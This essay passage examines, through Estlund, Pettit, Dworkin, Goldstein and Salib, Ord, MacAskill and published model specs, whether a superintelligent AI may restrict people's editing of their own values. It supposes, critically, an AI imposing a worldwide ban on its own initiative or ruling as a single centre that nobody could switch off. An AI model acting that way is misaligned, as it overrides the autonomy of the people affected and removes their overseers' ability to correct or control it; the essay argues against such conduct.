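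The service conception also gives an AI little authority to enforce coherence. The AI has to serve reasons the woman already has, and she may have no reason to keep her values close to her neighbours'. If Raz is right that reason often can't rank good ways of life, there may be no correct answer for the AI to know.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may tell her neighbour to give up salt, for example, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to lock his kitchen. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

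A superintelligence could settle part of that disagreement with its track record. If it had correctly predicted the side effects of ten thousand implants, few reasonable people would doubt its prediction for the next one. It couldn't build such a record on whether a love of wilderness is worth keeping, because people would disagree about which of its past answers were right.

But Estlund thinks some authority doesn't require consent. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger after a plane crash to follow her instructions and help the injured. Refusing would be wrong, so Estlund concludes that it wouldn't release the passenger from her authority. An AI might gain authority this way if an edit that made people violent were spreading through a city. It is much harder to see what a man does wrong by refusing to let an AI decide whether he may stop loving the woods.

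### Who holds the key

Philip Pettit argues that even a kind master dominates his slaves. Sparrow used this objection against the God Machine, and it would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake. But Pettit doesn't think all interference is domination. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for it that evening and she refuses, she interferes with him on terms that he controls, so she doesn't dominate him.

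In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that a state can interfere without dominating if its citizens share equally in controlling it. When a law goes against them, they should be able to see it as bad luck rather than the work of somebody else's will. By this standard, an AI could enforce a waiting period on value edits if people could contest its decisions, amend its rules and switch it off. Yudkowsky's Last Judge would not be enough, because the judge looks at a predicted future once and then has no further say.

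An AI that reliably obeyed every vote is a harder case, because people could not make it obey if it stopped. Every constitution also depends on soldiers choosing to respect it, as the AI's defenders could point out. But an army has many members who can each refuse an unlawful order, while a single AI has no separate members who could do the same.

### What people would have agreed to

An AI guided by CEV might say that people do control it, because it acts on what they would want if they knew more. Ronald Dworkin's 1973 essay on Rawls, "The Original Position", gives the classic reply to such claims, which is that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagines that on Monday he would have sold a painting for $100 because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would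 have agreed on Monday.

Dworkin's seller would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas CEV relies on what people would agree to with better information. But the reply still holds if we change the example to match. Suppose the owner thinks her painting is a masterpiece, but it is a forgery and she would gladly take $100 for it if she knew. A buyer may tell her this and make an offer, but he may not simply take the painting and leave the money. Knowing about the forgery makes him surer that she would agree, but she has not yet agreed.

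Hypothetical agreement does justify some things. Surgeons operate on an unconscious man because he would want them to and they can't ask him. The woman at the clinic is awake, so the AI can ask her. After her edit, the guru's follower is more like the unconscious man, because her answers may only repeat what the edit makes her say.

Dworkin recognised that imagining an agreement can also help people find good reasons for a rule. If everybody would accept a ban on obedience edits after seeing what gurus do with them, the AI can publish the evidence and let people vote, and any authority the ban then has comes from that vote.

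OpenAI now gives its models similar instructions in its Model Spec, which describes how they should behave. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the company warns that a model undermines human agency and risks "paternalism or worse" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or what a future society should choose. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made.

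### Fair principles for people who disagree

If predicted agreement isn't enough, people who disagree about morality need another way to choose an AI's principles. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true morality and build it into machines. Such principles would keep anyone from simply imposing their views on the rest. Gabriel prefers principles that combine a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, rather than having an AI follow only one of these.

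He explores three ways to find such principles. People could look for values that the world's moral traditions already share, such as human rights. They could ask what everyone would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where nobody knows their place in society or their idea of a good life. Or they could combine everybody's actual views by voting or a similar method.

Existing human rights protect religious converts, but most moral traditions have no settled view of clinics that edit values. Behind a veil of ignorance, a woman wouldn't know whether she would turn out to hate her own envy or to have a son who wanted to obey a guru. She would probably accept a delay but reject a general ban, because if she hated her envy, a delay would make her wait a month and a ban would leave her envious for life. But this agreement is hypothetical, and Ronald Dworkin argued that hypothetical agreements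 don't bind anyone. Voting gives people a real say, but six people in ten could outvote the other four every time.

Gabriel's standard is easier to meet for rules about what the AI may do than for rules about what people may do. Someone who wants to edit her own values and someone who finds the idea repulsive could both accept that an AI shouldn't push anyone into it. They are unlikely to agree on a ban unless value editing starts to cause harm that both recognise.

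In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues propose AI systems that actively help people and communities to live well, as well as avoiding harm. The group includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They warn that this becomes paternalism if a system hides its idea of a good life and pushes everybody towards it. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user asks for help in living up to her own higher aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets or enforces the aims.

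Alice was asking for guidance when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. A man who asks the AI to make him wait a month before any value edit is also asking for guidance, but a ban he never requested is imposition. The distinction is less useful once Alice changes her mind and wants fast food. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of that person's long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. They leave both questions to future research.

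They are more definite about oversight, which they want to spread across many legitimate centres. Communities would adapt AI systems to their own values, under public rules that they could inspect and revise. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow core socialist values set by the Communist Party. An AI that kept all of humanity's values coherent would be the kind of single centre they want to avoid, even if the values were much better than the Party's. But their remedy assumes that many independent systems exist. A superintelligence that already ruled the world could give each community different advice and still make every important decision itself.

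### What the companies tell their models

The companies that might build a superintelligence have published rules for their current models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) organises the company's rules around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Mowshowitz, the new version leaves the company's "red lines" unchanged. Under the red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), human safety and human rights are paramount.

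OpenAI also rejects something close to CEV's basic idea. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command instead, and OpenAI gives respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom as a reason. A superintelligence built this way would not ban value editing on its own initiative. It might do so if somebody high enough in the chain told it to, and OpenAI, which writes the Spec, is at the top.

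Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgement. When a person wants to do something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy. Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's diversity. The document's tests for legitimate power are whether people gained it through a fair process, remain accountable for it and use it openly. A secret or irrevocable ban on value editing would fail those tests. University of Oxford commentary criticises Anthropic for omitting international human rights standards, which Gabriel's search for shared values might have supplied.

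Both companies have asked the public for advice. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which 1,000 representative participants helped write principles for an Anthropic model. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Spec that respondents disagreed with, but rejected some of their proposals as too risky. Because the companies can refuse, the public has influence but not control. That may be enough for a product that customers can stop using, but it would give a company very weak authority to restrict what all of humanity may do.

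A draft charter that grew out of a May 2025 workshop deals with enhancement more directly. According to *Human Dignity*, a review of the draft, the charter forbids altering anyone's mind without consent and lets "every person and community" choose how much technology to adopt, up to radical enhancement. The review notes that these choices can conflict, for example when a village rejects enhancement but one of its members wants it. It suggests letting her choose for herself, though she might have to leave the village. Leaving would not help her under a worldwide ban.

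### The case for ordinary institutions

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib argue that the far future doesn't need a new kind of ruler. They defend liberalism, by which they mean markets under democratic government, as the best way to run even a civilisation spread across many planets. They compare people who now expect catastrophe to Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but did not foresee how elections, welfare states and new kinds of work would change its course.

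They argue that a central planner can't look up what people want, because much of that knowledge is tacit and some of it may not exist until a person faces a real choice at a real price. A woman might not know how much she would give to be rid of her envy until a clinic offered to remove it for a month's wages. They add that even a perfect AI planner could not improve on a market that has no failures, because such a market already reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Taxes and transfers can then make the distribution fairer.

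Value editing weakens that argument because this kind of efficiency depends on what people prefer. If an AI edited everyone to prefer what they already had, any distribution would be efficient, however unequal. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that markets serve preferences, and that pleasure, art or friendship might matter in ways that preferences don't capture. Their case for markets therefore needs a separate rule to protect people's preferences from anyone who could gain by changing them.

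They give five arguments for democracy and concede that the far future weakens one of them, the argument that majorities tend to be right. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but a superintelligence might do better alone.

Two of the arguments are about rulers' incentives. A leader who needs the support of half the voters finds it cheaper to provide things that benefit everybody, such as roads and research, than to bribe each supporter. Elections also make promises credible. A rich elite that fears a revolution can promise to share its wealth, but the poor have little reason to believe it unless they get votes that the elite can't easily take back. An AI that needed nobody's support would have neither of these reasons to provide public goods or give people votes.

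Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it allows people with different values to compromise, and because it corrects mistakes. They expect this correction to become more important as the range of possible futures widens. Voters can correct a mistake without knowing which policy is best, because they only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge.

This is a better reply to a wise AI than any claim about the wisdom of voters, though editing could undermine it too, because people edited to be content wouldn't notice that things were going badly. A long ban would hide a different kind of mistake, because voters who had never met anyone with an edit wouldn't know what they were missing.

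Goldstein and Salib respond to the fear of lock-in by pointing out that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument assumes a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed. They doubt that the many groups in a free society would agree to create one, and elections, separated powers and individual rights all help to stop one from forming. They also suggest that lock-in may matter less than people think, because markets can benefit selfish people whose values never improve.

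The first part is persuasive as advice about what to build, but it doesn't help people who already live under a single superintelligence, which is by definition a dominant institution. The second part again relies on measuring welfare by preferences. If today's preferences include a serious moral mistake, such as indifference to animals, an efficient market will satisfy those mistaken preferences very effectively.

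### Waiting until humanity has thought

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that radical self-modification should wait until after what he calls the Long Reflection, or at least until people have thought enough about the particular change. The Long Reflection is the long period he wants humanity to spend working out what kind of future would be best, once it has made itself safe from extinction and collapse. He thinks the best future might well let people take on many new biological forms. But he warns that changing human nature too early could destroy what is most valuable in it before anyone understands what that is, and could also divide humanity so deeply that people could no longer share a vision of the future.

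This comes close to the argument that an AI may restrict editing to keep humanity coherent, but Ord is concerned with changes that could alter the course of the whole species, and removing one woman's envy won't do that. The unity he values is the ability to make plans together, which the four keep when they lose interest in wilderness. He also gives humanity a reason to wait, but that doesn't give an AI the right to make it wait.

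In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes the long reflection as a period in which the world is safe from calamity and people can debate what a flourishing society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before humanity locks in its values or spreads to other stars. He treats the full version as an ideal to approximate. He also notes the paradox that a society might have to lock in some institutions, such as those that protect free speech, to keep the debate open.

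Goldstein and Salib call such proposals "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning they sound liberal but might not be in practice. An economy growing 3% a year becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years (they say roughly 360), so a society that wanted to think for 200 years before any radical change would have to block even modest growth. They wonder whether it would also have to ban AI development and space settlement. If the long reflection only means the debate free societies already have, they don't see what its supporters are adding.

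The growth figure is a good objection to requiring that reflection finish before anything changes. It is a weaker objection to Ord's proposal, which would let ordinary life continue and delay only the steps that could permanently set humanity's course. But someone would still have to stop a country that wanted to take those steps early. A two-century delay would also be hard on individuals if it covered small edits, since a sixty-year-old woman who hates her envy would not live long enough to get permission to remove it.

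Goldstein and Salib imagine a superintelligence that fits millions of years of human reflection into an hour and then reaches conclusions most people reject. Society could force everyone to obey, which would be illiberal, or it could let the AI publish its proposals and argue for them like anybody else, with no special power to carry them out. They suspect the AI might then persuade few people. That would be a loss if the AI is right, but Estlund would say that being right doesn't entitle it to do more than argue.

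In 2026, MacAskill proposed viatopia, an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards a wonderful future. It includes material abundance, low risk of catastrophe, better collective decisions and keeping options open. Formally, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future.

Goldstein and Salib worry about the threshold for a viatopia. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could try to seize power and end democracy, with a 20% chance of success. If it succeeded, society would reach 50% of the best possible value, whereas a liberal society would reach 45% for certain. Assuming that failure has no value, the coup's expected value is 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. The coup is therefore a much worse choice, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option MacAskill's view recommends.

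He can easily answer that defining a good target doesn't tell anyone to maximise the chance of reaching it. The example is still a useful warning for an AI that has such a target. If the AI calculated that humanity could reach the target only with a worldwide ban on value editing, it might impose one at terrible risk, even though people could do nearly as well without it.

### Votes for copied and modified minds

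Elections can authorise a rule only if people agree on who may vote. Goldstein and Salib discuss this problem for AIs, which are cheap to produce and easy to design with particular opinions. If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could decide elections. They suggest denying votes to AIs that only do what a particular person wants, since those votes would duplicate that person's. For AIs with aims of their own, the law could cap their combined share of the vote or limit their reproduction. It could also require new AIs to have randomly varied ideologies or to hold basic liberal values. They don't choose between these options, and think the choice depends partly on whether AIs have welfare that matters morally.

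They expect the future's inhabitants to include enhanced humans and uploaded minds, but they do not settle how either should vote. Copying a person, unlike editing one, raises the problem of how many votes to count. Suppose one of the four copies herself eleven times. If the AI counts all twenty-one people equally, the share of the territory left wild falls from 30% to about 14%. If the twelve versions of her share one vote, it stays at 30%. Sharing a vote seems fair on the day she makes the copies, but less so after twenty years, when they have different jobs, friends and opinions.

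Editing an adult's values does not give them an extra vote, so that justification would not support a cap on the votes of edited people. A state also could not easily apply the idea of installing liberal values to adults. Requiring those values as a condition for creating an AI resembles a safety standard, but requiring them as a condition for an adult's right to vote would be compulsory moral enhancement.

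### Rules short of a ban

An elected legislature could consider several rules for value editing that are milder than a ban, and an AI could draft and argue for them. Each rule addresses some of the objections to a ban but not others.

| Rule | Objection it answers | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Hard paternalism, since anyone who still wants the edit can have it | Somebody needs the right to impose the delay |
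| Reversibility | The edit takes away later choices | Hard paternalism towards people who want a permanent change |
| Independent advice | The AI decides in the person's place | The AI may influence the advisers |
| Limits only on competitive advantage | Paternalism, since the rule protects other people | It needs an authority that nobody can escape |
| Expiry date | Rulers never have to ask for permission again | People under the rule must put up with it until then |
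| Vote for the modified | Some people live under a rule they had no part in making | A majority can still be paternalistic |

A waiting period is good for a rash applicant but slightly insulting to a woman who has thought about her envy for ten years. The AI could reduce the insult by starting the wait from the day she first registered interest. It could also let people choose a longer wait in advance, as the man did with the key to his alcohol cupboard. The extra time would not be paternalistic, because they would have asked for it.

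A reversibility rule should require clinics to keep reversal available without forcing anybody to use it. That would suit most applicants, but it would frustrate the young Russian, who wants his change to be permanent. If he understands what he is giving up, only a hard paternalist would refuse him for his own sake. The legislature might still refuse him to protect other people, for instance if permanent partisans could never compromise.

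Advice leaves the decision with the applicant, but a superintelligence might be extremely persuasive. If it could talk 99 applicants in 100 out of an edit, its advice would have almost the same effect as a ban. Applicants should therefore be able to choose their own adviser, independent of both the clinic and the AI, and to meet people who have had the edit and kept it.

The other five rules can work in one country, but limits on competitive advantage, such as a tax on fast-growing types of people, have to apply everywhere, so they need the most legitimacy. Pettit's conditions matter most for these limits, because people who can't leave have only their share of control to protect them.

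How well an expiry date limits a rule depends on the vote needed to renew it. If six voters out of ten ban editing for ten years and a bare majority can renew the ban, the same six can keep it for ever. If renewal takes seven votes, they have to persuade at least one of the other four. A ban also tends to last because nobody can have the edit and then argue against the ban from experience. A legislature could let a small number of volunteers have the edit during the ban, so that voters have some evidence when they decide whether to renew it.

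Giving modified people a vote would be straightforward for the four, who still have their own opinions about taxes, schools and forests. The guru's follower is harder, because she will vote however he tells her to. If Goldstein and Salib's rule for obedient AIs applied to her, she would lose her vote. But opponents of women's suffrage made a similar argument, that wives would only double their husbands' votes, and a state that may disqualify people for being too devoted could soon disqualify many others. It would be safer to let her vote in secret, even though the guru will sometimes control her vote as well as his own.
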